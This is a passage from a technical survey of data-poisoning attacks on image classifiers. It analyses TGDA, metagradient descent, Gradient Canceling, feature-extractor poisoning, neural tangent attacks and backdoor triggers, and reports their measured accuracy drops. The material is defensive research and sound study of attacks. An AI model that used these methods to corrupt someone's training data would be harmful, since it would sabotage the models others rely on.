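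The attack handles any number of classes and can have one of two goals. In "error-generic" poisoning, the attacker maximises an ordinary multi-class loss on the validation set. In "error-specific" poisoning, the attacker relabels the validation examples with the desired mistakes and minimises the loss on those labels. In both cases, the attacker chooses the poisoned point's label at the start and keeps it fixed.

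The experiments were small. On spam and ransomware detection, the models learned from 100 examples, and the attacker added up to 20. With about 15% of the training data poisoned, the error on spam rose to as much as 30% for two linear models and 25% for a network with ten hidden units. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. On all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images and up to 60 poisoned ones, the attack almost doubled the error of logistic regression. An error-specific attack with 40 poisoned images raised the error on eights from about 20% to 50%, mostly by making the model misclassify them as threes.

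The one test on a convolutional network was much less successful. It used only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and ten poisoned ones. The network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, but said the main limitation of their work was that they had not evaluated such networks thoroughly.

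They also noticed that the images made against the convolutional network looked the same as the clean originals, whereas those made against logistic regression were visibly altered. They suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this. Another possibility is that the gradient gave the search little useful direction, so the images hardly changed.

Muñoz-González and colleagues make the poisoned points one at a time, a simplification they took from earlier attacks. Unrolling doesn't require this simplification, because one backward pass can give the gradient for every poisoned point.

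### TGDA: the implicit derivative at a moving model

TGDA, the attack of Lu and colleagues, goes back to the inverse Hessian but doesn't wait for training to finish. It alternates between two updates:

1. The attacker takes one step that raises the validation loss, using the implicit derivative at the defender's current parameters.
2. The defender's model takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data.

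In TGDA, the attacker uses the same gradient as the influence attack, which is the general form of the one in Poison SVM, but evaluates it at parameters $w_t$ that are usually not a stationary point. TGDA computes only the product of the implicit derivative and the validation gradient, without forming the derivative as a matrix. Lu and colleagues describe this as avoiding the calculation of the implicit derivative.

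For this it needs the vector $v$ that solves $Hv = \nabla_w L(D_v,w_t)$. TGDA finds it by conjugate gradient, an iterative method that uses only products of $H$ with a vector. The attacker can get such a product from two ordinary gradients, since

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+hz)-\nabla L(w)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$.

Conjugate gradient, like Koh and Liang's way of avoiding the full matrix, needs positive curvature in every direction. At each iteration, it sets the step size by dividing by the curvature along its search direction. If that curvature is close to zero, the step can be enormous, and if it is negative, the step goes the wrong way.

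Where the training loss has negative curvature, even an exact implicit derivative would mislead the attacker. Suppose the curvature in some direction is −0.01 and the poison adds a small slope $g$ to the training loss. The stationary point moves by $+100g$, but it is a maximum in that direction, so gradient descent moves away from it. Twenty training steps with a learning rate of 0.1, TGDA's default settings for the defender, would move the parameters by about $-2g$. The implicit derivative thus has the wrong sign and is about 50 times too large. Lu and colleagues say that TGDA corresponds to unrolling infinitely many training steps. This requires the infinite sum to converge, which it doesn't do with negative curvature.

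A model that hasn't converged causes a different problem. The formula gives the response of a defender who takes a single Newton step with the Hessian held fixed, which means jumping to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. In the list-fitting example the loss is quadratic, so the response of $1/4$ is correct even at $w = 1.5$. But the slope of the validation loss is 0.5 there and 1 where training ends, so the attacker's gradient is half what it should be. In a network, the curvature at $w_t$ may also be very different from the curvature where training ends.

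In TGDA, the attacker adjusts the weights of a generator, a network that turns clean images into poisoned ones, rather than adjusting the pixels directly. This restricts the poison to images the generator can make. Lu and colleagues found that poison made against neural networks looked very similar to clean images, while poison made against logistic regression did not. They suspect the generator isn't expressive enough to produce strong attacks on neural networks.

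### Who moves first, and where the defender restarts

Several variations on MNIST show which parts of TGDA matter. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points at ε = 3%.

| Version of TGDA | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Defender moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Defender's updates start from the clean weights | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
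| Generator without pretraining | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Letting the defender move first in the attacker's simulation more than halved the damage to the convolutional network but barely changed the result for logistic regression. Starting the defender's updates from the clean weights every time also weakened the attack, presumably because the poison never changed the attacker's copy of the model much.

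Lu and colleagues normally train the generator to reproduce clean images before the attack. Without this pretraining the attack nearly failed, which they take as evidence that poison must look like clean data. But the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that an untrained generator is a bad starting point for a difficult search.

The number of steps had a less consistent effect. With one attacker step per round, increasing the defender's steps from one to 20 raised the drop on the fully connected network from 1.01 to 1.50 points, which fits the idea that the derivative is more useful when the model is better trained. With 20 attacker steps per round, the same increase lowered the drop from 1.71 to 1.19 points. The drop for logistic regression also fell, from 3.06 to 2.57 points. The attack's effect evidently depends on more than how well the defender's model has converged.

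Poison made against the convolutional network transferred well, lowering the fully connected network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison designed for that network. Poison made against the fully connected network lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.62 points and logistic regression's by only 0.13. In earlier experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues, by contrast, poison made against a convolutional network affected logistic regression no more than random label flips did, while poison made against linear models noticeably harmed a small neural network on spam and malware data. Their convolutional test used only ten poisoned images, so its result is weak evidence about transfer in general.

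### CIFAR-10 and two steps of unrolling

On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with MetaPoison, a 2020 attack designed to make a network misclassify chosen images. They gave MetaPoison the indiscriminate goal instead. It unrolls only two training steps but averages the resulting gradient over several networks, here 24. The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points at ε = 3%, with hours in brackets.

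| Network | Clean accuracy | Label flip | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 (0) | 1.13 (35) | 4.29 (42) |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 (0) | 2.05 (108) | 5.54 (162) |

The spread over three runs was at most 0.12 points, so the differences are not noise. Lu and colleagues attribute MetaPoison's weaker results to its original purpose. The short unrolling may also have contributed, since by the formula above, two steps capture only 19% of the full response in a direction where $\eta h = 0.1$, and less in flatter directions.

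The hours are hard to compare because TGDA ran on eight GPUs and the paper doesn't specify how many MetaPoison used. If an hour on eight GPUs counts as eight times the computation of an hour on one, TGDA's extra damage took a lot of computation.

### Replaying a whole training run

TGDA approximates the end of training, and MetaPoison covers only a small part of it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, by researchers at MIT and Stanford, differentiates through the entire training run. A "metagradient" is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to any continuous choice made before training, such as the learning rate, the weight given to each example or the pixels of the training images.

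Standard software could in principle compute this gradient by treating training as one long program. But it stores the intermediate results of every operation, which would take terabytes even for MNIST. Handling one training step at a time reduces the storage to one copy of the model's state per step, which is still too much for large models.

The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, saves only some of the states and recomputes the rest. Suppose that training takes 1,000 steps. REPLAY runs through them once, saving every hundredth state. It then replays the last hundred steps from step 900, saving every tenth state, and replays the last ten from step 990, saving every state. After passing the gradient back through those ten steps, it deletes their states and moves on to the ten before. For $T$ training steps with $k$ segments at each level, this requires on the order of $k\log_k T$ saved states at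 a time and $1+\log_k T$ training runs. In the example, $k = 10$, so REPLAY needs about 30 saved states instead of 1,000, and about four runs' worth of training steps.

If all randomness in training is fixed, the replayed states match the originals exactly, so REPLAY avoids the error that back-gradient makes when it steps backwards. It also does not assume convergence or an invertible Hessian. The method is slow because differentiating through a gradient calculation takes two to three times as many operations as the calculation itself, and these operations use relatively high-precision arithmetic and lack the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training. The researchers nevertheless used it on models with up to two billion parameters.

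### Why an exact derivative was not enough

Applied to ordinary training, REPLAY often returned infinite values, and the gradients were generally useless for optimisation. The derivative was exact, but it only predicted the effect of changes to the data that were too small to be useful.

The recursion for unrolled training suggests how this can happen. Each step multiplies earlier effects by $1-\eta h$. For a convex loss and a learning rate that isn't too high, this factor stays between −1 and 1, so a small disturbance never grows. In a direction with negative curvature, the factor exceeds 1. If it stays at 1.01 for 1,000 steps, the disturbance grows about 21,000-fold.

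The researchers' solution was to change the training procedure until it responded more steadily, a property they call "metasmoothness". To measure it, they train three models, on the original data, on slightly perturbed data, and on data perturbed twice as much in the same direction. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in weight $i$ between the first two models, $\Delta_i'$ the change between the last two, and $d_i$ the size of the total change. The measure is

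$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\;\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i').$$

It equals 1 if every weight keeps moving in one direction as the perturbation increases. Low values mean the weights often reverse direction, so a gradient computed at the original data poorly predicts the effect of larger perturbations.

The researchers then tried a fixed list of changes to a ResNet-9, a small image network, and to its training. They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of the image, with averaging. They also scaled down the network's final output, widened the layers, and moved batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, before the non-linear functions. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The metagradient could raise the validation loss more when the training procedure was smoother.

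### A thousand poisoned images

For the poisoning experiment, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 (2.5%) of the training images. The attacker had to keep the poisoned pixels within the valid range, but could also optimise the labels, which could split the probability between several classes.

At each step, the attacker trains a network with new random starting weights and a new data order. The attacker then computes the metagradient of the network's loss on a sample of validation images and moves all 1,000 poisoned images and labels a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. Poison that worked for only one seed would fail at the next step, so this procedure avoids the dependence on a single seed that weakens the evidence for Gradient Canceling.

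The attack lowered test accuracy from about 92% to 78%. The researchers report that a single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83%, so the attack could reduce accuracy more than replacing the deep network with a very simple one would.

An attacker can't make the defender use a smooth training procedure, so the researchers added the same poisoned data to a standard version of the network's training. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop seen with the smooth procedure. The two versions are closely related networks, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether the poison would work on a very different architecture.

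The paper gives no running time for the attack. Training lasts 12 passes through the data according to the text and 18 according to the table of settings, or 1,920 and 2,880 steps at 250 images per step. If one metagradient takes as much compute as six training runs, which is a rough guess based on the figures above, 300 attacker steps would take as much as 1,800 training runs. The model-targeted attack of Suya and colleagues would also need 1,800 training runs to poison MNIST at ε = 3%. But the metagradient attack's compute per step hardly depends on the number of poisoned images, because one backward pass computes the gradients for all of them.

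Unrolled training has also been useful outside image classification. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) differentiates through $T$ training steps to poison regression models by adjusting both the inputs and the target values.

### Two figures for Gradient Canceling

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* describes its attack as an order of magnitude better than earlier ones. The comparison is with Gradient Canceling, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the paper's own protocol. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Gradient Canceling did about as much damage on CIFAR-10 as the metagradient attack did in its own paper, though the two experiments differ in several ways.

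| | Gradient Canceling's own paper | Metagradient paper's re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, modified for smoothness |
| Clean accuracy | 94.95% | about 92% |
| Poison | added, ε = 3% | replaces 2.5% of the training images |
| Pixel values | no limit stated for this result | restricted to the valid range |
| Accuracy drop | 13.73 points | less than 1 point |

The metagradient paper attributes the gap to its limit on pixel values. On MNIST, clipping the poison to the range of the clean data had reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop by more than a third, while replacing images instead of adding them changed it only from 9.55 to 9.62 points. Neither paper measures the effect of each difference separately on CIFAR-10, so the order-of-magnitude advantage has been shown only under the metagradient paper's protocol. The metagradient attack's 14-point drop doesn't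 depend on the re-run, and the attack achieved it with valid pixel values and slightly less poison.

### Non-convexity or a poor derivative?

The metagradient result suggests that non-convexity alone does not protect a network. The ResNet-9's loss was still non-convex after its training was made smooth, and following the gradient of the attacker's true objective did a lot of damage. The earlier attacks on networks used derivatives that were truncated, evaluated at models that had not finished training, or dependent on positive curvature that a network may not have. A poor derivative also weakens an attack when the loss is convex. When Liao and colleagues replaced TGDA's conjugate gradient with KFAC, the accuracy drop for logistic regression almost doubled.

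But besides its derivative, the metagradient attack differs from TGDA in that it optimises labels as well as images, changes pixels directly instead of through a generator, and uses a new network at every step. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement. Testing MetaPoison's two-step gradient or TGDA's inverse Hessian in the same set-up would show how much the exact derivative contributes.

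Non-convexity still matters. A convex loss and a moderate learning rate keep small disturbances from growing, which is one reason the derivative of a convex model is reliable. Ordinary network training lacks this guarantee, and even the exact derivative failed there. The important factor in the metagradient experiment seems to have been a steady response to changes in the data, which convexity encourages but a suitably designed network can also have.

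The attacker needed a smooth network to find the poison, but in the test on standard training, the poison still lowered a less smooth network's accuracy by about ten points. For that network, at least, the attack was difficult largely because the poison was hard to find, and much less because the network could withstand it.

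## Convex attacks on frozen features and linearised networks

Many developers take a network that someone else has trained, keep its weights fixed, and train only a new final layer on their own data. The fixed part, called a feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers (the features), and the new layer, called a linear head, classifies that list. Training the head is a convex problem, however complicated the extractor is. In the toy network that predicts $abx$, fixing $a = 1$ turns the loss $(ab-1)^2$ into $(b-1)^2$, which has a single minimum and no saddle. Researchers can also make a whole network approximately convex by replacing it with a linear approximation. In both cases the attacker regains some of the guarantees of convexity, but the attacks run into other problems.

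### Features that no image has

Dogfish, a task of classifying images as dogs or fish, trains an SVM on features from a frozen extractor. If an attacker could insert feature vectors directly, all the results for SVMs would apply. A zero gradient at the target would mean that training ends there, and the min-max attack would keep its certificate. But a real attacker has to supply an image, and there may be no image with the features they want.

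Suppose an image is a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1, and the extractor outputs the two features $(x, x^2)$. No image has the features $(0.5, 0.5)$, because $x = 0.5$ gives $(0.5, 0.25)$. An attacker targeting an SVM can instead set $x = 0$ in half the poison and $x = 1$ in the other half. This gives the same average features, and therefore the same total gradient if both points lie inside the margin, but it takes two distinct images where one feature vector would have been enough. Even a mixture can't produce the features $(0.5, 0)$, because the average of $x^2$ is never less than the square of the average of $x$. A filter that checked only the range of each feature would still accept $(0.5, 0)$.

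The 10% certificate that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for Dogfish remains valid for real images, because a limit on the damage from any permitted feature vector also covers the vectors that real images produce, though it may be too pessimistic. The attack itself may do more damage than anyone could do with real images. An earlier attack on Dogfish by Koh and Liang doesn't show whether real images could do as much damage because, as Steinhardt and colleagues point out, it aimed at particular test images and not at overall error.

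### Poisoning a linear head

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured how much this difficulty matters. They used two extractors, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 itself and a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Both were trained by contrastive learning, which needs no labels and teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. The defender then trained a linear head on labelled CIFAR-10 images. The paper calls the ResNet-18 setup "fine-tuning", but the extractor stays frozen in both.

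The attacker knows the extractor's weights and the training data, and can add images. With 512 features and ten classes, the ResNet-18 head has only 5,130 parameters, so Gradient Canceling has to satisfy 5,130 equations. For a whole ResNet-18 there were more equations than pixel values to adjust, but here there are far fewer.

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points at ε = 3%. Accuracy on clean data was 89.71% with the CIFAR-10 extractor and 93.03% with the ImageNet one.

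| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful target head, installed directly | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| TGDA, any pixel values | 4.28 | 5.19 |
| Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, images kept close to clean ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Gradient Canceling, features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Features turned into images by a decoder | 4.22 | 5.11 |
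| Features turned into images by matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |

An attacker who can insert features directly does almost exactly as much damage as the target head, using features only slightly larger than normal ones. Convexity alone can't explain this, because logistic regression is also convex, and Gradient Canceling got only about a third of the way to its target there. The targets here presumably need less poison.

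Most of that damage disappears once the attacker has to use plausible images. Without limits on the pixels, the attack works, but the poisoned images are noise, with values about 100 times larger than those of clean images (290 times with the ImageNet extractor). When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to the normal range and penalised changes to the original image, the drop shrank from 29.54 to 2.50 points. They conclude that realistic poison is much harder to make for a frozen extractor than for a network trained from scratch. That may be true, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier experiments with clipped poison used MNIST and did not penalise changes to the image.

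### Working backwards from the features

Since features are easy to poison and images are not, Lu and colleagues split the problem into three steps. They choose a harmful head by altering the weights of the clean one, use Gradient Canceling to find poisoned features $\zeta$, and then look for images with those features, a step called inversion.

One way to invert features is to train a decoder, a network that turns them back into images. A plain decoder produced blurred images. Adding connections that pass it intermediate features from a clean image made the output sharp, but the clean image then largely determined the output, and the output's features were still far from the ones the attacker wanted.

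The other method, feature matching, adjusts the pixels directly. For a wanted feature vector $\zeta$, the attacker starts from the clean image $x_0$ whose features are closest and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x)-\zeta\|^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|x-x_0\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the extractor and β sets how closely the poisoned image must resemble the clean one. With β = 0.25 the pixels stay in the normal range for the CIFAR-10 extractor, and accuracy drops by 6.30 points. With β = 0.05 the drop is 14.37 points, but the noise is easy to see and the pixel values reach 5.5 times the normal range.

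The method comes from a targeted attack in which the attacker makes a poisoned image whose features match those of a particular test image. An image with the desired features certainly exists in that case, because the test image has them. In an indiscriminate attack, the desired features come from an optimisation that does not require that any image could produce them. Relabelling may also weaken the attack, because each poisoned image takes the label of the clean image it started from, whereas the desired features cancelled the gradient when paired with their previous labels.

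The 21.53-point drop with the ImageNet extractor, an apparent exception, depended largely on 181 images with abnormally large pixel values among the 1,500 poisoned ones. Removing them cut the drop to 7.21 points. That is still more than the 4.40 points from constrained Gradient Canceling, and feature matching had a similar lead over that attack with other extractors and on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes.

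Filtered poison caused its largest drop, 15.33 points, on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images labelled for cancer. Lu and colleagues suggest that a task is easier to poison when it is very different from the extractor's original training data. But they trained this head on only 5,000 images, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and small training sets made several earlier attacks look stronger than they were.

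### When the extractor is trained too

If the defender also updates the extractor, the training problem is no longer convex, and the poisoned features change during training. For example, an attacker who wants a feature of 5 from the toy extractor $ax$ with $a = 1$ can supply $x = 5$. If training then moves $a$ to 0.8, the feature becomes 4, and the gradients the attacker balanced no longer cancel.

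Lu and colleagues did not test added poison in this setting. Their only experiment with a trainable extractor applied Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise to every training image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy dropped by 7.55 points when the extractor was frozen, by 26.43 when it was fine-tuned, and by 74.84 when training started from random weights. The last figure comes from Huang and colleagues' paper. The three results were nearly the same with the ImageNet extractor.

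So the convex problem was the hardest of the three to poison. This makes sense because the noise gives the network an easy cue to each image's label. A network that is still learning its features can rely on that cue, whereas a frozen extractor responds to the noise only as far as its existing features allow. The result may not hold for an attacker who adds a few images and leaves the clean data intact.

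### Replacing a network with its tangent

The other route to convexity is to approximate the network. If its weights stay close to their starting values $w_0$, its output is roughly

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The right side is linear in the weights, though not in the image, so training it with squared error is a convex problem. Its frozen features are the entries of the gradient $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$, one for each weight. The dot product of two images' gradients is the neural tangent kernel, $k(x,x')$, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the prediction for the other.

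In the toy network at $a = b = 1$, the approximation to $abx$ is $(a+b-1)x$. If the label at $x = 1$ changes from 1 to 1.1, fitting the approximate model moves both weights to 1.05, and the real network's output there is 1.1025, very close to the label. If the label changes to 4, both weights move to 2.5, and the real output is 6.25. The approximation fails when the weights have to move far, because it holds the gradient features fixed at their starting value of $(x,x)$, while the real network's features change with the weights.

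In a very wide network, training changes each weight only a little because thousands of weights contribute to the output. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* states in its introduction that infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps become kernel machines whose kernel stays constant throughout training. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) acknowledges that this is only an approximation for finite networks, but still uses it to design backdoors.

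Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used the approximation to remove the inner problem altogether. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training images, $K_v$ the matrix between validation and training images, and $Y$ the training labels. During training, the predictions on the training images approach $Y$ at a rate that $K$ determines. Starting from predictions of zero, the average wide network's predictions on the validation images at time $t$ are

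$$K_v\,K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta K t}\right)Y,$$

where η is the learning rate. This formula has the training images in it, through the kernel, but not the trained weights. The attacker can therefore differentiate the validation loss with respect to every training image without training a network or computing an implicit derivative. The formula also describes the average over many random starts, so the attack doesn't depend on one seed.

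### An attack that needs unfinished training

By default, Yuan and Wu perturb every training image instead of adding a few crafted points to an intact dataset. They keep the perturbations within a small limit per pixel and leave the labels unchanged. Their method therefore produces a kind of unlearnable example, and like other such methods, it did little harm when they perturbed only part of CIFAR-10.

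With all the images perturbed, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.92% to 33.29%. The attacker knew nothing about the network, which was trained with a different loss from the one in the formula and on randomly flipped and cropped images. The approximation evidently doesn't have to be accurate to produce harmful noise.

The attack's strength depended heavily on $t$. The 33.29% accuracy came from $t = 8$, and accuracy rose to 52.51% at $t = 4{,}096$ and 81.45% with unlimited training time. As $t$ grows, the exponential term vanishes and the formula gives the exact solution of the convex training problem, which Poison SVM and the influence attack assume the defender reaches. Here, using that solution produced the weakest attack. Yuan and Wu explain that noise designed for unlimited training takes effect only after about a million steps, and real defenders stop long before then.

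Computation is another limit, because the kernel matrix for 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries. Yuan and Wu divide the data into blocks and solve each one separately, ignoring the interactions between blocks. When they used a kernel for fully connected networks, computing perturbations one image at a time left ResNet-18's accuracy at 89.78%, while computing them in blocks of 4,000 images reduced it to 39.68%. The attack therefore depends on computing perturbations for many images jointly. The full set took about five hours to compute.

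Newer methods outperform the neural tangent attack. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, trained a ResNet-50 on perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. Five of the seven alternatives reduced accuracy more than the neural tangent attack did. The network reached 55.32% accuracy under the neural tangent attack, compared with 30.76% under error-minimising noise and 32.21% under a method that changes one pixel per image.

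The perturbations are also easy to counter. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used adversarial training, in which the defender alters each training image to raise the loss and trains the network on the result. This restored accuracy to 83.41%, against about 85% on clean data. They also report that greyscale conversion and image compression weaken the attack, and that the attack had little effect on contrastive learning.

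A likely reason for this weakness is that the noise is simple. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that logistic regression could fit 99.79% of the perturbed training images, compared with 48.04% of the clean ones, so even a linear classifier can use the noise to predict the label. This simplicity may also explain why such a rough approximation of a network was good enough to design the noise. However, such perturbations can also work in other ways. In the same tests, another method left ResNet-50 with 57.95% accuracy, although logistic regression fitted its images no better than clean ones.

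### Backdoors and learned features

A linearised network cannot learn new features. For a backdoor attacker, who relies on a hidden trigger, that is a disadvantage. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* compares a linear classifier with a single neuron that adds a squared term:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

Here β is the strength of the squared term and $u$ is the input direction it depends on. The clean data form two overlapping clouds of points, one per class. The attacker moves a fraction π of one class's points a distance α in the trigger direction and relabels them as the other class.

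In the linear model, the poison tilts the weights in proportion to πα. The trigger also moves a test point by α, so the push towards the wrong class grows as πα². With the squared term, training sets β in proportion to πα², and the term grows as α², so the push grows as πα⁴. If the attacker has 100 times fewer poisoned points, the trigger must be ten times stronger for the attack to work on the linear model, but only about three times stronger for it to work on the neuron.

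On a task based on the MNIST digits 3 and 8, with π = 1% and α = 1, the trigger worked 97% of the time against the neuron and 15% against the linear model. The neuron was also more accurate on clean inputs, at 97% compared with 85% for the linear model. On a ship-or-bird task from CIFAR-10 with α = 3, the trigger's success rate was 97% against the neuron and 28% against the linear model. There was no gap on purely synthetic data with α = 1, where the success rate was 8% against both models.

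The experiments behind these figures are quite artificial. The "images" are random points drawn from bell-shaped distributions fitted to real images, and the analysis sets $u$ to suit the trigger instead of learning it. Training the neuron with $u$ fixed is a convex problem, so the comparison shows the effect of having a useful feature, not of non-convexity. However, the paper also tests a neural network trained with frozen and with learned features, and learning the features reduced the trigger strength needed at every poison fraction.

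"Networks are harder to poison" can therefore be true only of indiscriminate attacks, if it is true at all.
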